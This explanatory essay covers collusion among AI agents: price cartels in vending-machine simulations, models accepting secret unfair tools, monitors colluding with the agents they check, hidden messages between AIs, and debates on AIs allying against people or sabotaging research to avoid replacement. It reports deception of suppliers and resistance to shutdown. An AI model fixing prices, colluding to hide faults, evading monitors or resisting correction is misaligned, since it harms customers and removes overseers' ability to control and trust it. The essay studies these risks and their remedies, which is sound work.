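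A model whose goal is to finish with the most money has reason both to join a cartel and to undercut it. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers bought 90 bottles a day and all three models charged $2.15, each would sell 30 bottles and make $19.50. By charging a cent less, Sol could sell all 90 and make $57.60.

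Opus 5 was hardly more reliable. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) covers Arena games in which the model noted that the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, applied to what it was considering, then coordinated prices anyway. It also broke 11 truces. Because the simulated year has a fixed end, perfectly rational agents would expect any such agreement to unravel from the last day backwards. The models still made agreements, though they often didn't keep them.

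Anthropic has traced some of the misconduct to training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which behaved better but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Running a business alone at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

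Anderson blames the same training for Claude's cartels and writes that the bad behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training. This seems right for deception but not for price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive conduct by the model, but it still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors.

Price-fixing became more common again with a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to price-fixing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted much more with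 the other agents in general.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also joined cartels in the Arena, although it paid its customers' refunds and quoted real prices to its suppliers. An instruction to make money and a way to contact rivals may therefore be enough to lead a model to fix prices, even if it isn't generally dishonest and didn't have the training that Anthropic discarded.

More recent results are better for customers but not for suppliers. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude in four Arena games in September 2026, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Four games are too few to show that newer models no longer fix prices.

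### Would an agent accept an unfair advantage?

The models in the Arena devised their own cartels. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether models would accept a means of colluding that someone else offered them. It uses two four-player games. In one, a card game, players bluff and challenge each other's claims. In the other, players compete for apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river.

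The researchers offered a player a tool to share with a partner of its choice, either a secret channel between them or secret strategic advice for both. They told the player that the tool was unfair to the other players. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, often while acknowledging the tool was unfair. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice 49 per cent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the advice 90 per cent of the time.

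Claude had also refused tools available to every player on equal terms, so its earlier refusals were poor evidence that it could tell fair advantages from unfair ones. Qwen had accepted those tools.

The instruction to win explains only part of this behaviour. Without it, the eight models with downloadable weights accepted as often as before. GPT-4.1 accepted the advice 14 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, but still always accepted the channel.

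A single agent can prevent many alliances by refusing to join them. When GPT-4.1 accepted the advice, it chose Claude as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's attempts led to an alliance.

Four small models then played using the tools, and the partners gained a lasting lead over the other players. Bluffing is part of the card game, so a model that accepts help there might not accept it in business. The effect of neutral wording is more worrying, because a vendor selling a price-fixing tool is unlikely to describe it as unfair.

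### Side deals against the agents' own principals

Agents can also make deals that harm the people they act for, and economists have studied the same problem among employees. Jean Tirole (1986) considered an owner, a worker and a supervisor who reports on the worker. Suppose a task sometimes turns out to be easy, and the worker will then be overpaid by 10 unless the supervisor gives the owner proof that it was easy. The worker would pay the supervisor up to 10 to hide the proof, so the owner must offer the supervisor at least 10 to get it.

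The owner can reduce this cost by putting less of the worker's pay at stake. If the worker stands to gain only 4 from the supervisor's silence, a reward of 4 is enough. But with less pay at stake, the worker usually has less reason to do the job well.

A company that uses one AI model to check another's work is in the same position as the owner. The two models could collude without money by taking turns overlooking each other's mistakes. If the company rewards both for reports that list no problems, they may do this without communicating.

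Anthropic has tested a milder version of this danger, in which an AI checker favours work by AIs like itself. It asked Claude models to score records of an AI agent's work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. The work was attributed either to Claude or to another AI. Opus 4.7 was slightly more lenient when it believed that Claude had done the work, by at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, while Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. The models had nothing to gain from being lenient, so the test covers favouritism but not side deals.

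Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1990) found that a principal can gain by letting two agents trade favours, depending on what the agents know about each other. Suppose a firm promises $100 to whichever of two sales agents sells more. If the agents know only the sales figures, which the firm can see too, they can agree to split the money whoever wins. Each then gets $50 however little it does, so the prize no longer motivates either of them.

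Now suppose the firm pays both agents for their total sales, and each can see how hard the other works, though the firm can't. An agent acting alone has a reason to slack off, because it makes all of the effort itself and gets only part of the reward. But the two can agree to work hard and hold each other to it, which gives the firm supervision it couldn't have provided itself.

Rivalry works better when the same luck affects both agents. If a recession cuts everyone's sales, the firm learns more about effort by comparing the two agents' sales than by looking at the total.

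AI agents can often read each other's logs and messages much faster than a person can, so they may know more about each other than their principals do. They could use that knowledge to keep each other honest or to enforce side deals between them.

### When rivalry protects the principals

Suppose agents for two companies build a piece of software together, and each finds a fault in it. Each agent can report the fault it found or hide it. The companies need to know about the faults, but training has rewarded the agents for work that appears to have none. If only one agent reports, it gets credit for being careful and the other gets the blame. The table gives the first agent's payoff before the second's.

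| | Second agent hides | Second agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent hides** | Agents 3, 3; each principal 0 | Agents 0, 4; each principal 2 |
| **First agent reports** | Agents 4, 0; each principal 2 | Agents 1, 1; each principal 5 |

An agent does better by reporting than by hiding, regardless of what the other agent does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other hides, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. Two rival agents therefore both report, and each principal gets 5.

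The agents face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would prefer that they both hide. If they can make binding promises, or each expects the other to choose as it does, they can cooperate and get 3 each, while each principal gets 0. The methods that helped two agents trade a bicycle for money honestly also help these agents deceive their principals.

Now suppose the agents are perfectly aligned, so their payoffs match their principals'. Reporting gives an agent 5 instead of 2 if the other reports, and 2 instead of 0 if the other hides. Both therefore report, however good they are at cooperating.

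For cases in between, let each agent give weight *a* to its principal's payoff and 1 − *a* to its own. If the pair cooperates, hiding is worth 3(1 − *a*) to each agent, and reporting is worth (1 − *a*) + 5*a*. They report if *a* is greater than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Below that point, they cooperate to hide, and the principals lose everything they would have gained from rivalry between the agents.

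Principals benefit from agents that are good at cooperating only if those agents are sufficiently aligned with them, so a developer that improves cooperation before alignment could leave principals worse off. Once agents are sufficiently aligned, skill at cooperating does no harm in this game and can do a lot of good in others. For example, the two self-driving cars that both took the motorway were loyal to their passengers but could not agree on which of them should take the other road.

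The side deal is easier to sustain when the same agents keep working together. They can go on hiding faults as long as δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. The principals could change the pairs often enough to keep the chance of two agents meeting again below one in three. This might not be enough if the agents are copies of one model, since each may expect any other copy to hide faults too. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family.

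Training can make the problem better or worse. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its agents attacked Hugging Face partly because training them to work under an orchestrating agent had taught them to defer to other agents. If developers instead reward agents for how much each contributes to a shared task, agents may claim credit for work they didn't do or hide their methods from other agents. Adding another model to look for bad behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem, because as long as collusion brings high rewards, training will also favour agents that collude more subtly or make a deal with the monitor.

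### Who is liable?

Competition law applies to companies and people, not software, so a firm is generally responsible for a price-fixing agreement it makes through its agent, much as it would be if a sales manager had made it. Executives can be personally liable too. Idowu and colleagues mention two waste companies in Sydney that agreed to charge higher prices. An Australian court fined the companies AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million. It also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing companies for five years.

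A firm's liability also depends on how its agents colluded. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a message like Sol's proposal of a $2.15 floor would be strong evidence of one. Agents that match each other's public prices without communicating may have made no agreement, and parallel pricing alone doesn't violate Section 1, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

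The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried another approach against Amazon, challenging a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie under Section 5 of the FTC Act rather than the Sherman Act. Section 5 prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not always require an agreement. The FTC alleges that the algorithm raised prices and kept them high if competitors followed, bringing Amazon more than a billion dollars in additional profit (Schwartz, 2026, *Stanford Law Review*).

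### What reduces collusion?

Leniency programmes give members of a cartel a reason to expose it. The first to confess escapes punishment while the others pay, so each has to worry that another will confess first. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion. MAN had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Idowu and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive arrangement and hand over its records would escape sanctions and keep or even increase its earnings, while later reports would earn less. In the fault-reporting game, for example, agents that can share their gains through a binding side deal get 6 between them by hiding faults and 2 by reporting them. A reward of slightly more than 2 for each report makes reporting the better choice for the pair. Each principal pays that amount and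 keeps nearly 3 of the 5 it gains from the reports.

The threat of another agent confessing first may have less effect on copies of one model, because each may expect the others to choose as it does. In that case, the reward would have to make confession worthwhile even when everyone confesses.

Audits can catch collusion that nobody reports. Regulators already search electricity bids for warning signs, such as prices that bunch together. Idowu and colleagues also cite studies in which machine-learning tools reliably separated collusive from competitive bids for public contracts. Some of these tools were trained on one country's data and still worked well in others.

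An audit can deter agents from hiding faults without catching every case. Suppose it finds the hidden faults with probability *q*, and each agent then loses 10. Each agent in a cooperating pair gets 3 − 10*q* on average by hiding and 1 by reporting, so the pair will report if *q* is above 20 per cent. But agents may learn to avoid whatever the auditors look for. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so auditors should check both conversations and results, such as prices and faults that come to light later.

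Penalties have reduced collusion in at least one simulation. Chica and colleagues (2024) studied Q-learning programs that set prices for competing platforms and reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalised programs for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large. This may be because one program has to raise its price first, and the penalty falls on that program.

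Outside a simulation, a banned agent can return under a new name, as it can to escape bad reviews, so penalising the principal makes more sense. Idowu and colleagues also warn that penalising all coordination would discourage useful cooperation.

Another option is to change the market to make collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others without their seeing it in time to respond. Hiding prices from sellers' agents might likewise have stopped them from matching prices to the penny in Anthropic's game. But buyers need to see prices, and a seller could send an agent that poses as a buyer. New competitors can help too. Three French mobile operators avoided selling low-cost plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012, which led them to launch cheaper brands of their own.

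*Institutional AI* tested published rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Pairs of language models ran competing firms that sold several products, and could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers compared three conditions:

- The agents had no rules against collusion.
- Their prompts contained a written ban on collusion.
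- A public document set out what was allowed, the penalty for each violation and how an offender could return to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market's results, and another applied the penalties and recorded them in a permanent log.

The enforcement programs influenced the agents' decisions only by changing the consequences. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models, including pairs from different developers. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50 per cent) without rules to 5 runs (5.6 per cent) with enforced rules, and average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale. The written ban alone made no reliable difference, which fits with Opus 5 coordinating prices despite noting the Sherman Act.

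This is good evidence that enforcement matters more than a prohibition in the prompt, but weaker evidence about agents that try to avoid detection. The enforcement programs and the researchers' main measures both relied on visible patterns in the market, so a pair of agents that found a less visible way to collude could have escaped both.

Someone must also have the power to enforce the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), explains how this power shrinks as agents cross organisational boundaries. A company that runs every agent in a system can audit or stop them all. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules and let its operator exclude offenders. On the open internet, agents may meet without any common authority. If two bicycle sellers' agents meet this way and agree never to go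 below $85, no operator will check their records, and the buyer may never learn of the agreement and so never complain.

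## Would AI agents with different goals ally against people?

AI agents with different goals might ally against people if people stood in the way of all of them and the agents could bargain more easily with each other than with people. Agents that share their principals' goals would have no reason to join, so the argument applies to agents whose training has gone wrong. It also applies to agents far more capable than today's, because they would be seeking control of the world's resources rather than a higher price for a product.

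### A bargain that people cannot read

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains the best-known version of the argument. Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person), each with a different goal, would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Like two FairBots, each could predict another's behavior from its code and decide whether to cooperate based on that prediction. People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they could not take part.

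If this is right, people cannot stay safe by having one such AI check another. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that designs microscopic machinery and a second AI that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paper clips. Although the checker has no interest in staples, the designer could give it a reason to approve a dangerous design, without the two exchanging a message, by committing itself to share half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it will approve the design, because half a universe of paper clips is far more than people would ever let it make.

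In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new AI inside the design. The new AI will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, and the checker can see this but people can't.

Both versions require the checker to confirm the goals of a large neural network. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and AIs might find it just as hard. Defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligence would be better than people at every kind of research, including this kind. Once AIs could build a new AI with exactly the goals they chose, they could use it to enforce their bargain. People would want the same method, but no AI in the alliance would have a reason to share it, and people could not tell a real method from a fake one.

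### Rivals that close ranks

The argument can also rest on history, without relying on agents reading code. Powerful groups that hate each other have often cooperated against a weaker one. European states fought each other for centuries, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia with fairly little fighting among themselves. In 1900, troops from eight countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Japan, fought together to put down the Boxer Rebellion in China. Most of those countries were at war with one another fourteen years later.

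Rivalry between two stronger parties may not protect a weaker one. Suppose two industrial nations want a tribe's land, and the tribe offers to guide one of them to the best mines in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, the nation meets its rival a dozen times to discuss trade and borders, and hints at the tribe's offer to win a concession. The rival works out what is happening and makes a better offer, such as an equal share of the land, and the tribe never gets a chance to respond.

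The tribe loses because the nations talk to each other faster and more often than either talks to the tribe. AI agents could have a much larger communication advantage over people, since they can exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one.

Rivalry sometimes protects a weaker country. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France each wanted a buffer between their colonies rather than a shared border, though it lost territory to both. Sceptics also point out that colonists arrived from outside, whereas AI agents start out working for people under human laws.

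Defenders answer by imagining an island that begins hiring European servants and craftsmen in 1500 but forbids its own people to learn how European technology works. By 1800, the Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and do nearly all the skilled work. The islanders would be unlikely to still be safely in charge just because the newcomers began as their employees. The ban stands for people's inability to keep up with AI, so the story will not persuade anyone who expects people to keep up by using AI tools.

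### What has to be true

The argument rests on three premises:

- **The agents have goals of their own, and people are an obstacle to them.** People might switch the agents off, for example, or use land and energy that the agents want.
- **The agents can trust each other more than they can trust people.** They might read each other's code, predict each other because they think alike, or simply negotiate faster.
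- **People have little to offer.** If an agent could get more by siding with people than by siding with other agents, it would have a reason to do so.

Today's agents do not clearly satisfy the second premise. In the vending-machine games, models often broke their agreements with each other, and many of the agents that agreed to stop fighting over the codebase then asked a person to decide. But these agents had little to gain from excluding people, and a superintelligence might be much better at keeping agreements and at judging which other agents would keep theirs.

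The premises are also easier to satisfy if the agents have the same goal, because they would then have nothing to bargain over. Copies of one model, or models that different companies trained in similar ways, might share an unwanted goal.

### Can people design collusion out?

Some safety plans depend on AIs not colluding. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes one, "AI checks and balances", in which some AI systems critique, supervise and even rewrite others, so no single system would have to be safe by itself.

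The engineer Eric Drexler defends this approach in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that collusion is easiest for a few similar agents that can talk freely, watch each other and interact repeatedly. People who build AI systems can choose the opposite of each of these conditions.

In Yudkowsky's example, people could ask several different AIs for designs and have many others look for faults in them. Each AI would see only the information it needed, answer one question at a time with no memory of earlier ones, and send messages only through channels people had chosen. Drexler thinks developers would want much of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics lead to better answers.

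Suppose ten critics examine a dangerous design, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one reports it is about 89 per cent. If all ten reason alike and make the same choice, that chance falls to 20 per cent. A report helps only if people can confirm it, because colluding critics could otherwise hide a true warning among false ones.

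Drexler accepts that copies of one model need special care. For some purposes, people should treat them as a single source, however many there are. People can also save a copy's state and run it repeatedly with different inputs. A lie then has to hold up in every run, and the copy can't tell which run matters.

His opponents hold that sufficiently capable AIs will always collude, so he needs to show only that some arrangements would prevent it. Showing that AIs would collude under a different arrangement does not refute him.

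Yudkowsky has replied that if 20 minds much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to expect a human design to stop them. They would look for a way around it and might find one that no person had considered. He doesn't offer a proof, and he accepts that people might be able to keep weaker systems from cooperating. But he asks how those weaker systems would stop someone else from building stronger ones six months later.

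Drexler answers that systems can be superhuman at limited tasks, such as engineering or planning, without being the kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears. People could use them to strengthen the world's defences before anyone builds something more dangerous. For example, some systems could plan attacks in a simulation while others looked for ways to stop them.

Yudkowsky also objects that AIs can't catch each other lying without thinking about deception and other minds, which he would rather they didn't do. He would prefer a single AI that works only on an engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about minds. He expects this to fail too, but he is less certain of it.

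Both men think people could prevent collusion among moderately capable systems. They disagree about whether a clever design would still work on systems far more capable than its designers, and about how much people could achieve before such systems arrived.

Experiments with current models offer some support for Drexler's emphasis on variety. In the games with secret tools, Claude's refusals blocked nearly all of GPT-4.1's attempted alliances. But neutral wording often changed Claude's answer, so a critic that refuses to collude in one test may not refuse in another.

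### Would many AIs keep each other in check?

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, extends checks and balances from a single project to a whole society. If the world contains many AIs and each is small compared with the rest, none can take over. Each also benefits from rules that let it trade with the others, so it has a reason to defend those rules.

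The chapter's model is the US Constitution, whose designers assumed that officials would sometimes want the wrong things. They limited each official's powers and set institutions against each other so that nobody could easily become a tyrant. This system is slower than rule by one good leader, but much safer if a leader turns out to be bad.

However, the Constitution's checks work only because politicians find it hard to collude. If every branch secretly agreed on a plan, the separation of powers wouldn't protect anyone. Similarly, AIs could respect each other's rights and still hold power over people who have no way to remove them.

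People already treat other species this way. Cats have persuaded people to feed them, house them and pay for their medical care, even though each species has its own goals. But people also have cats spayed. People discuss this with each other and vets make it easy, while cats can't take part. A cat may have a lot of influence over its owner but none over the general practice of spaying.

Foresight recognises part of this danger, warning that AIs may cooperate better than people because they can make stronger commitments. AIs may also communicate without people noticing. The chapter describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but was allowed to discuss the weather. When someone asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. People found the answer puzzling, but a second AI understood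 the warning and changed its investment advice. Drexler's proposal to restrict what AIs can say to each other is therefore harder to carry out than it sounds.

The chapter also argues that AIs might gain by trading with people even if the AIs were better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 pages or design 100 machine parts, while a person can write 5 pages or design 1 part. If they trade two pages for each part, the person can write 5 pages and exchange them for 2.5 parts, instead of designing just 1. The AI gains too, because writing those 5 pages itself would take as long as designing 5 parts, and it gives up only 2.5.

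This shows that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. If the land and electricity that support the person could power the AI for another hour, taking them would let the AI design 100 more parts, while the trade gains it only 2.5. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while something else, such as law or force, protects their property.

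### People as another possible partner

Others question why AIs would side with each other. Two AIs with unrelated goals have no natural loyalty to one another. If both want control of the same resources, each is a threat to the other, and either could ally with people instead.

Yudkowsky argues that agents can gain from cooperating even if their goals differ. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the world at 1 and every other outcome at 0, including being switched off or the other AI winning. If people might switch both of them off, the AIs can agree to overthrow people first and then toss a coin for the world. Each values this agreement at 0.5, compared with 0 for being switched off.

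The agreement would be worthless if the AIs' goals were exact opposites, so that each would lose as much from the other's victory as it would gain from its own. The coin toss would then be worth 0 to each of them, no better than being switched off. In principle, people could build AIs with opposite goals. Yudkowsky thinks this would take far more control over AIs' goals than current training methods provide. Some critics counter that it is easy to train one network to seek whatever another avoids. Even if they are right, one of the two AIs might have a goal that is very harmful to people.

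An alliance between AIs may also be short-lived, like the one between the Soviet Union and the Western powers, which broke down after 1945. Its collapse would not help people if the AIs had already removed them from power. But an AI that expects its partner to turn on it afterwards has less reason to join, unless the two can merge their goals or find another way to make their agreement binding.

People are more likely to fare well if some of the AIs care about them a little. Suppose one AI wants people to survive without pleasure, and another wants them to survive with as much pleasure as possible. They might compromise by leaving people as they are. With enough such AIs, each wrong in a different way, their errors might largely cancel out. This is much less likely if the AIs learned from similar data and have the same faults.

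### A bargain among three

A simple example shows when people could break up an alliance between AIs. It is an illustration, and the numbers are not estimates of anything. Two AIs, A and B, and humanity want to control resources worth 1 in total. None of the three can secure anything alone, and groups can secure the following:

| Who works together | What they can secure |
|---|---|
| **A and B** | 1 |
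| **A, B and people** | 1 |
| **A and people** | *v* |
| **B and people** | *v* |

The two AIs, A and B, can get everything without people, so they lose nothing by excluding people. But people can offer either AI up to *v* to leave the alliance. The alliance is stable only if A and B each get at least *v*. Since they have 1 to share, *v* can be at most 1/2.

Suppose *v* is 0.4 and the AIs take 0.5 each. Even if people offered A everything that they and A could secure together, A would get less than 0.5, so the alliance holds and people get nothing. No stable arrangement gives people a share, because the AIs could leave it and divide that share between themselves.

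Suppose *v* is 0.6. People can offer A 0.55 and keep 0.05, which gives A a reason to change sides. B would then have nothing, but it can win A back by offering 0.7 and keeping 0.3. People can then offer B 0.4 and keep 0.2. The bargaining can go on forever, because whoever is left out can always make one of the others a better offer. People could still lose, though it's no longer certain.

Speed then matters. If A and B can make a binding agreement before people make an offer, people get nothing even when *v* is 0.6. The same happens if the AIs settle before people can improve on a first offer, as the two nations did with the tribe. People would do better to make their own binding agreement with one of the AIs first.

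The offers also have to be believable. If A is sure that B will give it the promised 0.5, and people offer A the whole 0.6, A expects to do better with people only if it thinks they are more than 83 per cent likely to keep their word. If A thinks B is only 80 per cent likely to keep its word, the alliance is worth 0.4 to A, and the threshold for people falls to 67 per cent. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts people relative to B, so people can gain by making the AIs doubt each other.

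Adding AIs can make an alliance more fragile if its plan needs all of them. If 20 AIs share everything equally, each gets 0.05 of the total, and people can break up the alliance by finding one AI with which they could secure slightly more than that. But if any 15 could carry out the plan, the alliance could still succeed after losing one. In that case, adding AIs gives a plot more potential members without making it depend on all of them. Dictators often keep their inner circles small because a larger circle contains more people who could join a coup.

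### What would change people's bargaining power?

In the example, *v* depends on what people control that an AI can't easily replace. It is higher if AIs need people to run power stations, make computer chips and repair machines, and lower if robots do this work. Defences that hold against even a very capable attacker also raise *v*, because they make people more useful allies. Courts or escrow arrangements that would hold people to their promises to an AI make people's offers easier to believe, but don't change what an alliance could secure.

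*v* could fall over time. As AIs improve, people contribute less to any alliance they join. In a war between AIs, a side that had to protect people might also be at a disadvantage against one that didn't care whom it hurt. An AI that expected *v* to fall might behave well while it waited.

Even if people and A defeat B together, A may then no longer need people and may keep their share. States face the same commitment problem when one of them is about to become much stronger. People would need to secure their share while A still depended on them.

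Fear of stronger AIs might give weaker ones a reason to side with people. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has much the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as people do. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful one to collect steel. The new AI might dismantle its creator's hardware for the metal. Giving the new AI the same goal wouldn't necessarily help, because if each AI wants to maximise the paper clips it makes itself, the two are still competitors.

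An AI could also try to pass on its goal by training its successor with the same rewards, but the successor might learn a different goal from them. Salib imagines that the first AI learns to value bending metal into paper clips, while the second discovers that it can make more by casting them. From the first AI's point of view, the second wastes metal. So an AI that can't solve the alignment problem has a reason not to improve itself.

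The same fear could make A distrust a more capable B. B might promise A half of everything and then destroy A, which people might be too weak to do. In the example, this risk would make people's offer more attractive to A without changing *v*.

But Salib thinks AIs might work together to stop people from building better AIs, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than people do, because they could show each other their code, might be copies of one another, and would at first be few in number. They would also have a selfish reason to sabotage the research, since people usually stop running old models once they have better ones. The plot could save humanity from a dangerous superintelligence, but the AIs would still be working together to deceive people and overrule their decisions.

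### If one of the AIs is aligned

If A is instead aligned with humanity, it has no reason to join a plot that leaves people with nothing, and good reason to report it. If A can't stop B alone, it can still bargain with B on people's behalf. With an equal split, A gets 0.5 and uses it as people would want. This holds even if *v* is 0.4, when people could not have broken up the alliance with their own offers. An aligned AI can understand B's code and keep up with the negotiations, so it can represent people in bargaining that Yudkowsky argues they would otherwise be left out of.

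Alignment with a single principal is not enough to protect everyone. Two agents that each do exactly what their own company wants could still agree to divide everything between the two companies, leaving everyone else with nothing.

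## Can people lose control of a group whose members each accept correction?

People can lose control of a group of agents even if each member is willing to wait for approval and accept shutdown. The group can still act without approval, or carry on after some of its members have stopped. A joint loss of human control is a state in which the principals together can no longer direct or stop their agents, whatever each agent would do alone. It doesn't require a deliberate alliance against people, or even a single agent that aims for it. Both rivalry and too much cooperation between agents can cause it.

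### Why one agent would wait

An agent may resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would leave its off switch alone. In the game, the agent can act at once, propose the action to a person and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. The agent's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

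Suppose the bicycle owner's agent has an offer of $65. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that accepting would be worth $25 to the owner. But there is also a 40 per cent chance that accepting would cost the owner $20, perhaps because the owner has just promised the bicycle to their sister. The agent compares three options:

- Accepting at once is worth 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 20 = $7.
- Switching itself off is worth nothing.
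- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 25 = $15, because the owner will approve a good sale and stop a bad one.

Waiting is worth $8 more than accepting at once, because the owner's veto prevents an expected loss of that amount. If the agent were 99 per cent sure the sale was good, waiting would still be worth 20 cents more.

This depends on the owner choosing well. If the agent is 60 per cent sure, it should wait if the owner is wrong less than about 35 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent sure, it should wait only if the owner is wrong less than 0.8 per cent of the time. A confident agent therefore has little reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

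The agent must also treat the answer as information about what the owner wants. If it thought the owner answered at random, waiting would never improve on the better of the other two options.

Waiting costs nothing in this game, since the offer will still be there when the owner replies. A rival agent can change that.

### Two agents that would each wait alone

An early version of the multi-agent off-switch game by Agrawal and colleagues includes an example about two states. Each state has an AI system that watches for cyberthreats, and both systems discover a dangerous weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each can respond immediately or wait for its government's approval. These are the payoffs, with the first state's first:

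| | Second system waits | Second system acts |
|---|---|---|
| **First system waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| **First system acts** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both agents wait, the governments can plan a joint response. If only one acts, it protects its own state's infrastructure and delays the other's response. If both act, they interfere with each other.

If either system were switched off, the other would get 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it would wait. A government that tested its own system in isolation would therefore find it corrigible.

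When both systems are running, each still does better by waiting if the other waits, because it gets 6 instead of 4. But if the other acts, each does better by acting, because it gets 3 instead of 2. So both waiting and both acting are Nash equilibria.

A system's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability that the other system waits. The two options are then worth:

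- waiting: 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*
- acting: 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + *q*

Waiting is better when 2 + 4*q* > 3 + *q*, which means that *q*, the chance that the other system will wait, must be above 1/3. If a system puts that chance at only 30 per cent, it expects 3.2 from waiting and 3.3 from acting, so it acts. The other system may be just as willing to wait, but act because it expects the first to act. Developers who make pessimistic assumptions about an adversary can therefore cause both systems to act even when neither state wants a confrontation.

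Rivalry causes this failure, and an agreement to wait would prevent it. A system that broke the agreement would get 4 instead of 6, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain by breaking it. The states therefore don't need a court or a penalty to enforce the agreement, as long as they believe it will hold.

A system's promise to wait might not be convincing enough on its own. Even a system that is about to act gets 4 instead of 3 if the other waits, so it has a reason to make the promise whatever it intends to do. The promise would be more convincing if each government could verify that the other's system needs a person's approval before it can act.

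The agreement is also more fragile when a system loses more by being left behind. If a system that waited alone got −6 instead of 2, it would need to be about 82 per cent sure that the other would wait. Agreement is also harder with more participants. Suppose that twelve states have such systems, that each system is 90 per cent likely to wait, and that one system acting does as much damage as in the original example. The chance that all eleven others wait is 0.9^11, or about 31 per cent. That is below 1/3, so a system should act even though it has good reason to trust each of the others.

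If the payoff for acting alone were 7, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and the agreement would need enforcement. A government might also drop the approval requirement before any crisis because it fears its officials would respond too slowly. Its system would then act exactly as the government asked, and the other state would have more reason to drop its own requirement.

### When both agents answer to the same person

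Agrawal and colleagues use the crisis only as an illustration. In their formal model, the agents have one human overseer, and everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what that payoff will be. These disagreements can make a group incorrigible even when nobody's interests conflict.

The published version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives the example of a firm considering two advertising campaigns. A separate agent controls each campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 to the firm and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. The manager knows what each campaign is really worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

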